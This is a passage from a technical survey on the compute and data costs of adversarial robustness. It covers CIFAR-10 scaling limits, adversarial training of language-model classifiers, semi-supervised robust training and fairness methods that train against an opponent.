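| ViT-L (larger) | 2,000 | 94.8% | 72.2% |
| ViT-B | 6,000 | 94.9% | 72.5% |
| ViT-L (larger) | 10,000 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

Judging by their training speeds, the last run took about 16 times as long as the first and gained 3.7 points, or about three points for each tenfold increase in training time. This is close to the rate for WideResNets. The transformer slightly outperformed the best WideResNet on both measures.

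### How far to trust the 90% plateau

If the network and dataset are unlimited, only the third term of the formula remains. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from this that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. The exact figure depends on the assumptions, as their fitted constants show when put through the straight-line conversion:

| Assumption | Lowest loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best generator they used (FID 1.65) | 0.56 | 84% |
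| Perfect generator (FID 0) | 0.48 | 90% |
| Perfect generator, no training runs excluded from the fit | 0.49 | 89% |
| Perfect generator, alternative formula | 0.52 | 87% |

The 90% plateau therefore assumes a generator that doesn't exist. With the best generator available to the study, the plateau would be only 84%, even with unlimited computation. FID is also an imperfect measure of how useful generated data is. A generator that copied the training photographs would have an FID near zero but add no new information.

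Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 processors. This is about 700 million times the computation of their best run. Under the formula, that computation would be used to train a network of about 3 trillion weights on 45 trillion images. The formula predicts 89% at that scale, slightly below their estimate of 90.5% for people, so $10^{30}$ operations is better read as the amount needed to come close to human performance.

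The experiments behind this estimate cover networks of 6 to 316 million weights and datasets of 5 to 100 million images. The estimate extends the range of model sizes about 9,000-fold and the range of dataset sizes about 450,000-fold. The conversion from loss to accuracy is also a weak point. It gives 126% accuracy at zero loss, so the real relationship must bend somewhere. The networks were also trained with label smoothing, which teaches them not to be fully confident, so even a perfect classifier would have a loss above zero.

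The formula predicts well within the tested range. It correctly predicted the loss on two synthetic datasets that were not used to fit it, and two other ways of fitting the data produced similar recommendations for model size. It is a good guide for dividing a compute budget and predicting the next few points of accuracy, but much weaker evidence for a permanent limit.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

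The human estimate comes from a small study. AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of those images and got about 64% right on average. If people also classified correctly every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that about a tenth of all the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. In some, the attack had blurred or distorted the object, and in others it had made a horse look like a dog.

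If this is right, nobody should expect a perfect score on the test. But part of the 9.5-point shortfall has nothing to do with the attack. The three raters did about 25% better on the unaltered versions. If that means percentage points, they still got about 11% of those wrong, which accounts for about three of the 9.5 points. The raters also knew the dataset well, and their colleagues had designed the study.

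A stricter count, which also used answers from the language model GPT-4, classed 727 images as invalid. Excluding them raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The network still fails on about a fifth of the valid images, so invalid images explain only a small part of the gap. The agreement between the human estimate and the 90% plateau may be partly coincidence, since the images in the study came from attacks on one network. Attacks on a better network might need more changes that also confuse people.

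### The best CIFAR-10 results in late 2026

The leaderboard's top score, 75.3%, comes from a network with the same design as the best one from Bartoldson and colleagues, plus a technique called MeanSparse. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals, on the assumption that they help attackers more than they help the classifier. The network's clean accuracy is 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary models. Bunzel points out that robustness papers rarely make this comparison.

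In November 2026, *DIGN* reported 76.1% under AutoAttack, apparently the highest score so far, for a much smaller WideResNet. The method adapts an existing robust network using noise and image filtering, and the paper reports a gain of 29 points over a TRADES network of the same width. A larger version had 82.1% clean accuracy and lost only 6.4 points under attack, compared with around 20 for the other leading models. Attacks adapted to noise-and-filter defences have lowered their scores before, so about 75% is the safer figure for the best robust accuracy until other researchers have tried to break *DIGN*'s defence.

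AutoAttack can greatly overestimate the robustness of an unusual defence. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examined networks with extra "dummy" classes, which absorb attacked images that would otherwise be assigned to a wrong class. One such network scored 58.6% under AutoAttack but 29.5% under an attack that took the dummy classes into account. A lead of one or two points under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a method is more robust than one that works very differently.

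More ordinary training helps models withstand some kinds of image changes, but it does not replace adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models against visible changes such as masks, corruptions and unusual artistic styles. Attacks succeeded 3.2 percentage points less often with ten times more training data and 13.4 points less often with a model ten times larger, though larger models also tended to have more data. None of these attacks used gradients to search for a worst case, and the original CLIP had almost no resistance to attacks that did.

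### Why attacks on text take more computation

A program can't change a word slightly, the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter, because language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It has to replace one token with another. The program can use the gradient to find promising replacements, but it then has to run the model on many candidates, keep the best one and repeat. If it tried 100 candidates at each step, one step would take about as much computation as 102 forward passes, compared with two for a PGD step on an image.

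Attacking the model's internal numbers avoids this search. The first layer turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a program can use PGD to adjust those numbers, or the signals in later layers, as if they were pixels. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, note that such methods find attacked examples with less computation than token search does. But the altered numbers usually don't correspond to any text a person could type, so a team still has to test the trained model against real text.

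### Model size and adversarial training for language models

Howe and colleagues used token search, but limited the computation by attacking only 200 new examples in each round. They added these to a growing pool, then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean text. Most of their models were classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, built from two families of language models. The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion weights.

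Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, attacks succeeded against the smallest model almost every time and against a 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. But on spam, one model was easier to attack than another that was 50 times smaller. Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the success rate of attacks from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but more computation in total.

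The attacker can also use more compute. Howe and colleagues found that, at every model size they tested, when the compute for adversarial training doubled, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute to keep succeeding 2% of the time. The attacker therefore has the advantage at a fixed model size. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. That depends on the trend continuing beyond the sizes they tested and on attacks staying similar to those used in training, since training against text added at the end of a prompt gave no reliable protection against text added at the beginning.

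In October 2026, Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, published a reanalysis of these data, having registered the method before looking at the results. It covers eight spam classifiers from the Pythia family. For each, Canale measured the total computation for adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until attacks succeeded no more than 10% of the time. The exponents refer to $N$, the number of weights in the classifier, which ranged from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion:

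| Quantity needed to reach the target | Growth with $N$ | Effect of a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | $N^{-0.42}$ | 0.38 times as many |
| Total computation for adversarial training | $N^{0.60}$ | 4.0 times as much |
| Share of pretraining computation | $N^{-0.40}$ | 0.40 times as large |

The first two rows imply that computation per example grows as $N^{1.02}$, almost exactly in proportion to model size, as expected from the usual operation counts. The third row follows from the second because every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text, so pretraining computation is proportional to $N$. Developers often train larger models on more text. If pretraining computation grew as $N^2$ and the other results stayed the same, computation for adversarial training would grow as the 0.30 power of pretraining computation.

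The exponent of 0.60 has a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78, but the largest uncertainty comes from the training procedure. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for up to five, and the attacks grew stronger more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks this probably inflated the computation that small models needed, which would make the exponent too low. The four smallest models all followed the same procedure, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the question. On three other tasks, the estimates were between 0.35 and 0.49.

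The choice of training attack mattered more than model size. When Howe and colleagues trained models against random tokens, a much weaker attack, no model of any size reached the 10% target against the stronger attack.

With the stronger attack, the largest spam classifier needed about 0.03% of its pretraining computation. By the $6ND$ rule, that is about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, a thousandth of the computation for the best CIFAR-10 network from Bartoldson and colleagues. The task was easier in some ways, since the attacker could add only a short string of tokens and the classifier started from a pretrained model. A team that downloads such a model doesn't have to do the pretraining, so the total computation for the defense matters more to it than the percentage of pretraining, and a smaller classifier takes less computation to defend.

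## Whether labels or compute run out first

Extra computation helps only if the network has enough images to learn from, and adversarial training needs more images than ordinary training does. A team that collects more images has to label them and compute attacks on them. Work since 2019 suggests that the team can skip most of the labelling but not the attacks.

### Why robust learning can need more data

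Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove that the gap exists in a simple setting. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and its class $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu, \sigma^2 I).$$

The entries of the mean $\mu$ have a typical size of 1, and the noise $\sigma$ is much larger. To learn from $n$ labelled examples, average them after reversing the sign of those from class $-1$:

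$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

The classifier then predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$.

If $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\sigma = 20$, a single labelled example gives about 99.4% clean accuracy. Each weight is almost pure noise, but that noise is independent of the next input, so it mostly cancels when the classifier sums a million terms.

An attacker can stop the noise from cancelling. By moving every number by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, the attacker lowers the score by $\varepsilon|w_i|$ each time, so the classifier stays right only if

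$$y\,(w \cdot x) > \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Noisy weights are large, and the attacker can exploit all of them. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the classifier's robust accuracy is zero after training on one example, about 2% after 10, about 55% after 17, and 99.5% after 27. Robust learning therefore takes 27 times as much data as ordinary learning in this setting.

Schmidt and colleagues give two general bounds, in which $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants:

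- If $n \ge c_1\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, averaging has a robust error of at most 1%.
- If $n \le c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, every learning method has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1 - 1/d)$, which is practically guessing.

The need for data thus grows roughly with the square root of the input's dimension, while one example remains enough for clean accuracy.

The second bound holds however much computation the learner has. After a few noisy examples, the best estimate of $\mu$ has only small entries. If none exceeds $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every input of class $+1$ and add it to every input of class $-1$. The learner then can't tell the two classes apart using what it knows. In the case above, this limits any method trained on one example to an average robust accuracy of about 71%.

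The result depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, like black and white pixels. Rounding each entry to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy too. A similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed to train a network on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

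### Robust overfitting

When images are scarce, longer adversarial training can make a network less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, call this robust overfitting. They trained networks against PGD and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout:

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
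| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this also happens with multi-step attacks, and robustness declines instead of vanishing. The network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images while getting worse at resisting them on new images.

Early stopping recovers most of the lost robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, tracked a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on them and kept the best checkpoint. That checkpoint reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself. By the unit count, running PGD-10 on 1,000 images after every epoch adds about 2% to the computation of PGD-10 training.

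Stopping early can also save a good deal of compute. On CIFAR-10, the best network appeared shortly after the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, but training continued past epoch 150. Stopping soon after the peak would save roughly a third of the computation or more.

Early stopping also changes the comparison between training methods. TRADES had seemed to beat PGD training by almost ten points on CIFAR-10, but when Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES to the end, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% under the same kind of attack, slightly above the published TRADES result of 56.6%.

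They tried several other remedies, including penalties on large weights, masking parts of images and blending pairs of images. Only adding 500,000 unlabelled images improved on early stopping alone, raising robust accuracy to 59.8% when the two were combined.

### Robust self-training

The recipe for using unlabelled images comes from Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*:

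1. Train an ordinary classifier, the labeller, on the labelled images.
2. Run it on the unlabelled images and record its predictions as pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network adversarially on all the images, treating the pseudo-labels as if they were real.

In the Gaussian setting, this removes almost the whole need for extra labels. Ordinary accuracy takes few labels, so the labeller is already good. The remaining examples only have to average out the noise in the weights, and they can do that without a human label. If the labeller is right with probability $a$, wrong pseudo-labels cancel some of the right ones and shrink the signal by a factor of $2a - 1$. The number of inputs needed then grows by about

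$$\frac{1}{(2a-1)^2}.$$

With the 99.4% labeller from the example, one label and about 28 unlabelled inputs can replace 27 labelled ones. A labeller that is right 75% of the time needs four times as many inputs, and one that is right 60% of the time needs 25 times as many. Carmon and colleagues prove a looser guarantee, which requires 72 times as many unlabelled inputs as the matching guarantee requires labelled ones, but this factor does not depend on $d$.

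"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" added 500,000 images to the CIFAR-10 training set from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Robust accuracy was 62.5%, up from 55.4% for the published TRADES model, and clean accuracy was 89.7%, up from 84.9%. Ordinary training on the same extra images gave no robustness.

SVHN's extra images come with true labels, which allowed a direct test of how much those labels improve robustness. Robust accuracy at 4/255 was 75.3% with 73,000 labelled images, 86.0% after adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels, and 86.4% when the added images had their true labels, so nearly all of the improvement came from the images.

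Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, reached the same conclusion independently. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, and using the true labels for those images raised it only slightly further, to 55.5%. These scores are well below current ones, but the comparison between labelled and unlabelled images is still useful.

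### The cost of attacking the extra images

Pseudo-labeling takes one forward pass per image. Most of the computation goes into attacking the images in every epoch, and an epoch over 550,000 images takes 11 times as much computation as one over 50,000.

Carmon and colleagues avoided most of this by limiting the number of weight updates. They doubled the batch size, filled half of each batch with extra images and kept the 39,000 updates of a standard 100-epoch run. That doubled the computation instead of multiplying it by 11, but the network saw each extra image only about ten times. The run still took 28 hours on four GPUs, and they expected longer training to help a little more.

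In January 2025, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, proposed training on only the most useful unlabelled images. Their method takes the labeller's internal representation of each image, from the layer before its output, and groups these representations into clusters. It then computes

$$\Delta d = |d_1 - d_2|,$$

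where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances to the two nearest cluster centres. A small $\Delta d$ suggests that the image lies near a boundary between classes, where an attack is most likely to succeed. The method fills about half of the subset with such images and the rest at random, because training on boundary images alone led to overfitting.

On CIFAR-10 with the same 500,000 extra images, the results were:

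| Extra images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 49.2% | 10.7 h |
| 50,000, at random | 85.2% | 52.4% | 14.3 h |
| 50,000, by clustering | 87.2% | 55.3% | 14.8 h |
| 100,000, at random | 87.1% | 54.2% | 14.3 h |
| 100,000, by clustering | 88.7% | 57.8% | 14.8 h |
| All 500,000 | 89.7% | 58.6% | 28.5 h |

Training with a fifth of the extra images gave nearly the same robustness as training with all of them, in about half the time. On SVHN, a tenth was enough, and training time fell from 8.4 hours to 3.9.

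The runs on selected images took less time because they lasted 100 epochs instead of 200, not because the dataset was smaller. Ghosh and colleagues count 50,000 processed images as an epoch whatever the size of the dataset, so every epoch takes equally long. When they stopped the run on all 500,000 images at epoch 100, it scored 57.6%, 0.2 points below the run on selected images. A different learning-rate schedule raised the full 200-epoch run to 59.8%.

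A team that already has the 500,000 images could therefore keep them all and train for less time. Clustering makes more sense when storage is limited. Clustering also helped more with a million generated images, where training on the selected fifth scored 57.2%, compared with 55.9% for training on the full set and stopping equally early.

### Better use of a partly labelled dataset

A method from March 2025 changes the attack instead of the dataset. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, argue that ordinary attacks alter only some of the fragile patterns in an image, so the network can keep relying on the others. Their method, WSCAT, looks for a change that does two things at once:

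$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x) \,\|\, p_\theta(x+\delta)\big) + \beta\, \ell_{\mathrm{con}}(x+\delta).$$

The first term rewards a change in the network's answer, much as TRADES does. The contrastive term $\ell_{\mathrm{con}}$ is large when the network's internal representation of the attacked image is unlike those of other images it currently puts in the same class. Neither term needs a true label, so the attack works on both labelled and unlabelled images.

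They kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and removed them from the other 46,000:

| Method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None | 59.0% | 25.4% |
| Robust self-training | 46,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |
| WSCAT, ordinary labeller | 46,000 | 76.7% | 48.0% |
| WSCAT, better labeller | 46,000 | 80.9% | 52.2% |

The better labeller is Mean Teacher, a method that learns from labelled and unlabelled images together. About five of WSCAT's nine points over self-training come from its training method and four from the labeller. A WSCAT epoch took 5 minutes 15 seconds on one consumer GPU, one second longer than self-training. The nine-point lead may be somewhat inflated, because Uesato and colleagues used a close relative of self-training with fewer unlabelled images and got 54.1% under a 20-step attack, while WSCAT's self-training baseline got 46.1% under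 a similar attack.

### An example with 4,000 labels and 50,000 unlabelled images

Suppose a team has 4,000 labelled images, 50,000 unlabelled ones from the same source, and plans 100 epochs of PGD-10 training. At 23 units per image, where one unit is a forward pass, the computation is:

| Step | Million units |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training on the 4,000 labelled images only | 9.2 |
| Labeller: 200 ordinary epochs on the 4,000 images | 2.4 |
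| Pseudo-labels for 50,000 images | 0.05 |
| Adversarial training on all 54,000 images | 124.2 |
| Adversarial training on the 4,000 and a selected 10,000 | 32.2 |

Using every image takes about 14 times as much computation as using only the labelled ones, and the labeller accounts for only 2% of the total. Judging by the WSCAT experiment, robust accuracy on images like CIFAR-10 would rise from about 25% to about 50%. At WSCAT's speed, the adversarial training would take about nine and a half hours on one GPU.

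Labeling the 50,000 images by hand instead would take about 69 hours at five seconds each. It wouldn't shorten the training, because the program has to attack each image whether or not its label is real. In the experiment by Uesato and colleagues, true labels added only 1.4 points. For small images like these, labels run out before compute does, and nine hours of GPU time replace most of them.

With larger images, compute becomes scarcer than labels. A person labels a big photograph about as quickly as a small one, but a 224-by-224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32-by-32 one. If the network does the same amount of work per pixel, the nine and a half hours of compute become about 19 days. Selecting 10,000 of the unlabelled images would cut that to about five days.

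### Wrong pseudo-labels and images from elsewhere

The formula for a fallible labeller assumes that its mistakes are random. If the labeller consistently labels deer as horses, more images only train the final network to make the same mistake.

The quality of the labeller matters on hard tasks. Zhang, Wu and Yang also tested WSCAT on 100 ImageNet classes shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, with 10,000 labelled images and 116,100 unlabelled ones. Even Mean Teacher was right only 45% of the time. The final network scored 7.3% under AutoAttack with Mean Teacher as the labeller and 4.6% with an ordinary one. A team in this position should put its effort into labels or a better labeller before running attacks on 116,000 images.

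A pretrained model can label images, but it doesn't make up for a lack of relevant ones. Ghosh and colleagues used CLIP, which was 86.8% accurate on CIFAR-10, to choose and label 50,000 web images. When they combined these with labelled CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy under PGD was 40.5% with 500 CIFAR-10 images, 43.2% with 5,000 and 57.4% with all 50,000. The labeller was equally accurate each time, so the improvement must have come from the additional CIFAR-10 images and their labels.

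Carmon and colleagues tested how much relevance matters by replacing part of their 500,000 images with random ones from the web. Adversarial training did nearly as well with 80% relevant images as with the original set, and still gained noticeably with 50%. Entirely random images brought almost no benefit but did no harm. In the Gaussian setting, if only a share $\alpha$ of the inputs is relevant, the total number needed grows as $1/\alpha^2$, so at 50% relevance it quadruples.

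Finding relevant images may itself take labels. Carmon and colleagues picked their 500,000 images with a classifier trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. They later reported that 8,000 labels were enough to match fully supervised training, but the images in that experiment had been picked using all 50,000 labels, so a team with only 8,000 would probably do worse.

Medical images are a more realistic case, because labels are expensive and collections differ between hospitals. Ghosh and colleagues trained on part of a set of 852 labelled chest X-rays, half of them from patients with COVID-19, and added unlabelled X-rays from another collection in which 73% were positive. Robust accuracy reached 56% with a tenth of the unlabelled images and 58% with all of them, while a classifier that gave every patient the same diagnosis would score 50%.

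## Whether fairness methods need an adversary

A model that decides who gets a loan can treat groups of people differently even when nobody attacks it. Some methods for reducing this unfairness train against an opponent, and the type of opponent determines the extra computation. Adversarial debiasing uses a small second network, which adds little computation to each training step. Individual-fairness training searches for altered inputs over several steps, much as PGD does, and these steps multiply the training computation. Both approaches have alternatives that need less computation and no opponent.

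### Adversarial debiasing

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train two models together. A predictor estimates the label, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000. An adversary receives the predictor's output and predicts the protected attribute, such as sex. If the output doesn't help the adversary at all, the rate of positive decisions must be the same for both sexes. To enforce equalised odds, meaning equal error rates across groups, they also give the adversary the true label.

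The adversary trains in the usual way to reduce its own loss, $L_A$. The predictor has a loss $L_P$ and moves its weights against

$$g - \mathrm{proj}_h\, g - \alpha h, \qquad g = \nabla_W L_P, \quad h = \nabla_W L_A.$$

The middle term removes the part of $g$ that lies along $h$, so that learning the task doesn't also lower the adversary's loss $L_A$. The last term, scaled by $\alpha$, raises $L_A$ by about $\eta\alpha\|h\|^2$ per step when the learning rate $\eta$ is small.

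A small artificial task shows why deleting the protected attribute is not enough. The inputs are the attribute $r$ and a measurement $u$ that tends to be higher when $r$ is 1. Ordinary training gave them about equal positive weights, $0.7u + 0.7r$. A model trained without $r$ would still use $u$, which partly reveals $r$. The debiased model learned $0.6u - 0.6r + 0.6$, which depends only on $u - r$, and $u - r$ is independent of $r$.

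The adversary can be tiny, with only five adjustable numbers on Adult, a standard set of US census records. The projection uses $g$ and $h$ separately, so a deep predictor requires one forward pass and two backward passes. That is 5 units of computation instead of 3, or 1.7 times as much as ordinary training. Without the projection, one backward pass covers both losses, and there is almost no extra computation. These figures are estimates because Zhang and colleagues report no training times.

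Debiasing lowered accuracy on Adult from 86.0% to 84.5% and nearly equalised the error rates:

| Error rate | Women, ordinary | Men, ordinary | Women, debiased | Men, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners predicted to earn more | 2.5% | 9.2% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| High earners predicted to earn less | 44.9% | 36.7% | 44.6% | 43.5% |

The gap between men and women with high incomes closed because the model became worse for men, while it barely improved for women. A team should check for this before it calls such a result fair.

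Each step takes little computation, but the method was hard to get working. The first models often ended up closer to equal decision rates than to equal error rates. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by raising $\alpha$ in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the step number, while shrinking the learning rate in proportion to $1/t$. They describe the training as "hard to get right and often touchy", and wrong settings quickly lead to divergence. Their proof that the method reaches fairness assumes that training converges and that the adversary's loss has a simple shape, which neural networks generally lack. A team that has to try 20 combinations of settings uses as much computation as about 33 ordinary runs.

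Results can also vary a good deal between runs. *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (Vargo, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) tested adversarial debiasing with its default settings on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Over ten random splits of the data, the gap in error rates between racial groups averaged 13.0 ± 6.5 points with adversarial debiasing and 25.8 ± 5.5 with an ordinary network. Reweighing, which balances the groups by giving some records more weight in training, left a gap of 9.2 ± 2.7 points without a second network. The comparison is not exact, because the paper combined reweighing with decision trees instead of a neural network.

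A regularizer adds a measure of unfairness directly to the loss, such as the squared difference between the groups' average scores, so it doesn't need a second network either. A team that can only do a few training runs has good reason to try these simpler methods first.

### Separate thresholds for each group

For group fairness, a team can also keep the trained model and change how its scores become decisions. If the model approves 25% of men and 8% of women, the team can sort the scores and lower the threshold for women until the approval rates match, without any training. Equalising two kinds of error at once may require choosing at random between two thresholds for some people.

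Cruz and Hardt (2024), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, used thousands of models trained on tabular data to compare post-processing, which adjusts the decisions of an accurate model, with other fairness methods. At every level of fairness, post-processing did at least as well as any other method they could feasibly run. They argue that earlier comparisons favoured more complicated methods because the methods started from different base models or met the fairness requirement to different degrees. Although Hardt helped develop this kind of post-processing in 2016, the size of the study makes it hard to dismiss.

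The strongest remaining argument for adversarial debiasing is that it needs the protected attribute only during training. Group thresholds need it for every decision, which the law may forbid. Vargo and colleagues point out that US lenders may not base credit decisions on an applicant's age. Adversarial debiasing also works for continuous predictions and continuous attributes. But a regularizer also needs the protected attribute only during training, so the case for a second network is narrow.

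### Searching for a similar person

Equal rates can hide unfair treatment of individuals. On Adult, adversarial debiasing more than halved the gap in error rates between the sexes, but it made predictions more likely to change when the record said "wife" instead of "husband". Individual fairness rules out such changes by requiring

$$D\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \le L\, d(x,x')$$

for every pair of people, where $D$ measures the difference in output and $L$ is a constant. This is a Lipschitz condition, like the ones behind some robustness certificates, but with a special distance. The fair distance $d$ ignores differences that should not matter. On Adult, it ignores sex, race and the combination of other features that best predicts sex.

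SenSR, which Yurochkin, Bower and Sun published in 2020, adapts adversarial training to this distance:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P'} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim P'}\big[L(f_\theta(x'), y)\big],$$

where $P'$ ranges over versions of the training data that lie within an average fair distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. The opponent can change a person's sex for free but has to pay for changing, say, their working hours. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SENSEI*, penalise the change in output instead of the loss on the altered person, much as TRADES does for images:

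$$\min_{\theta,\,\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y) + \rho\Big(\lambda\varepsilon + \max_{x'}\big\{D(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')) - \lambda\, d(x,x')\big\}\Big)\Big].$$

The weight $\rho$ sets the balance between accuracy and fairness, and $\lambda$ penalises distance. For each batch, the program takes several gradient steps to find the $x'$ that maximises the expression in braces. It then raises $\lambda$ if the average distance was above $\varepsilon$, lowers it if the average was below, and updates the model.

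SenSeI used 10 search steps per update for detecting toxic comments, 60 for predicting occupations from biographies and 100 for predicting income on Adult. The networks had one hidden layer, which contains nearly all the weights, so a search step takes about as much arithmetic as an ordinary training step. With $K$ search steps per update, SenSR therefore takes about $K+1$ times the arithmetic of ordinary training. SenSeI takes about $K+2$ times because it trains on both the original and the altered input. Its multiples for the three tasks were about 12, 62 and 102.

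These multipliers are manageable when the network is small. For the two text tasks, Yurochkin and Sun used BERT, a language model of about 110 million weights, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and searched only through the small network they trained on those numbers. But the steps still have to run in order, and the Adult run's 200,000 updates required about 20 million gradient computations. At half a millisecond each, they would take nearly three hours, even though the network has only 100 hidden units.

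### What the search adds

On text, a much simpler method performs almost as well as adversarial training. Counterfactual logit pairing replaces an identity word such as "gay" with a randomly chosen one such as "straight", then penalises any difference in the model's output. It takes about twice the computation of ordinary training because it runs the model on two versions of each text, with no adversarial search.

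The table includes this method and graph smoothing, a form of post-processing. Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy across classes. Consistency is the share of texts whose prediction stays the same when someone swaps the identity words or, in a biography, the names and pronouns.

| Method | Toxic comments, balanced accuracy | Toxic comments, consistency | Occupations, balanced accuracy | Occupations, consistency |
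|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.7% | 62.1% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| SenSR | 79.4% | 72.9% | 84.2% | 97.6% |
| SenSeI | 79.1% | 77.3% | 84.3% | 97.7% |
| Random swaps | 79.5% | 76.3% | 84.1% | 97.4% |
| Graph smoothing | 80.3% | 84.4% | 83.4% | 98.8% |

SenSeI led random swaps by one point on toxic comments, where each method varied by more than four points between runs, and by 0.3 points on occupations. It used about 6 times as much computation on toxic comments and 31 times as much on occupations. The best argument for its adversarial search is that it can find unfair treatment that nobody thought to list. The toxic-comment test partly checked this, since training used 25 identity words and the test used 50, but random swaps also generalised well.

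Lists of swaps are harder to write for tabular data, where many columns can hint at a person's sex. The Adult results show a clearer benefit from the search, with a larger loss of accuracy:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Consistency, husband or wife | Error-rate gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.9% | 84.8% | 17.9 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 8.2 points |
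| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 6.8 points |
| SenSeI | 76.8% | 94.5% | 4.3 points |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 84.4% | 94.2% | 16.6 points |
| Fair boosted trees | 81.5% | 94.4% | 11.4 points |

Boosted trees are a standard choice for tabular data. They add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Without any fairness method, they nearly matched SenSeI's consistency between husbands and wives and were 7.6 points more accurate. They did much worse than SenSeI on the gap between the sexes, so changing the type of model is not a general solution, but it is worth trying before spending compute on a search.

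The fair version of boosting, by Vargo and colleagues, can't use gradients to alter a person's data, because a tree's output jumps instead of changing smoothly, so it looks for a similar person among the training examples. That is enough for fairness if the data are varied, but it would not defend against attacks, since adversarial examples lie outside the training set. Training on Adult took 1,456 seconds, compared with 202 for ordinary boosting. The fair run had 200 boosting steps and the ordinary run had 1,000, so each fair step took about 36 times as long, even with a GPU. The fair run's trees were also deeper, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

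### Smoothing the outputs of a finished model

Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, leave the model unchanged and adjust its outputs so that similar people get similar scores. If $\hat y_i$ is the model's score for person $i$, the adjusted scores $f_i$ minimise

$$\sum_i (f_i - \hat y_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i \ne j} W_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2.$$

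The weight $W_{ij}$ is large for similar people and zero for people further apart than a chosen threshold. Suppose two people with $W_{12} = 1$ have scores of 0.9 and 0.3. With $\lambda = 1$, the adjusted scores are 0.7 and 0.5. Their average stays the same, and the difference shrinks by a factor of $1 + 2\lambda$.

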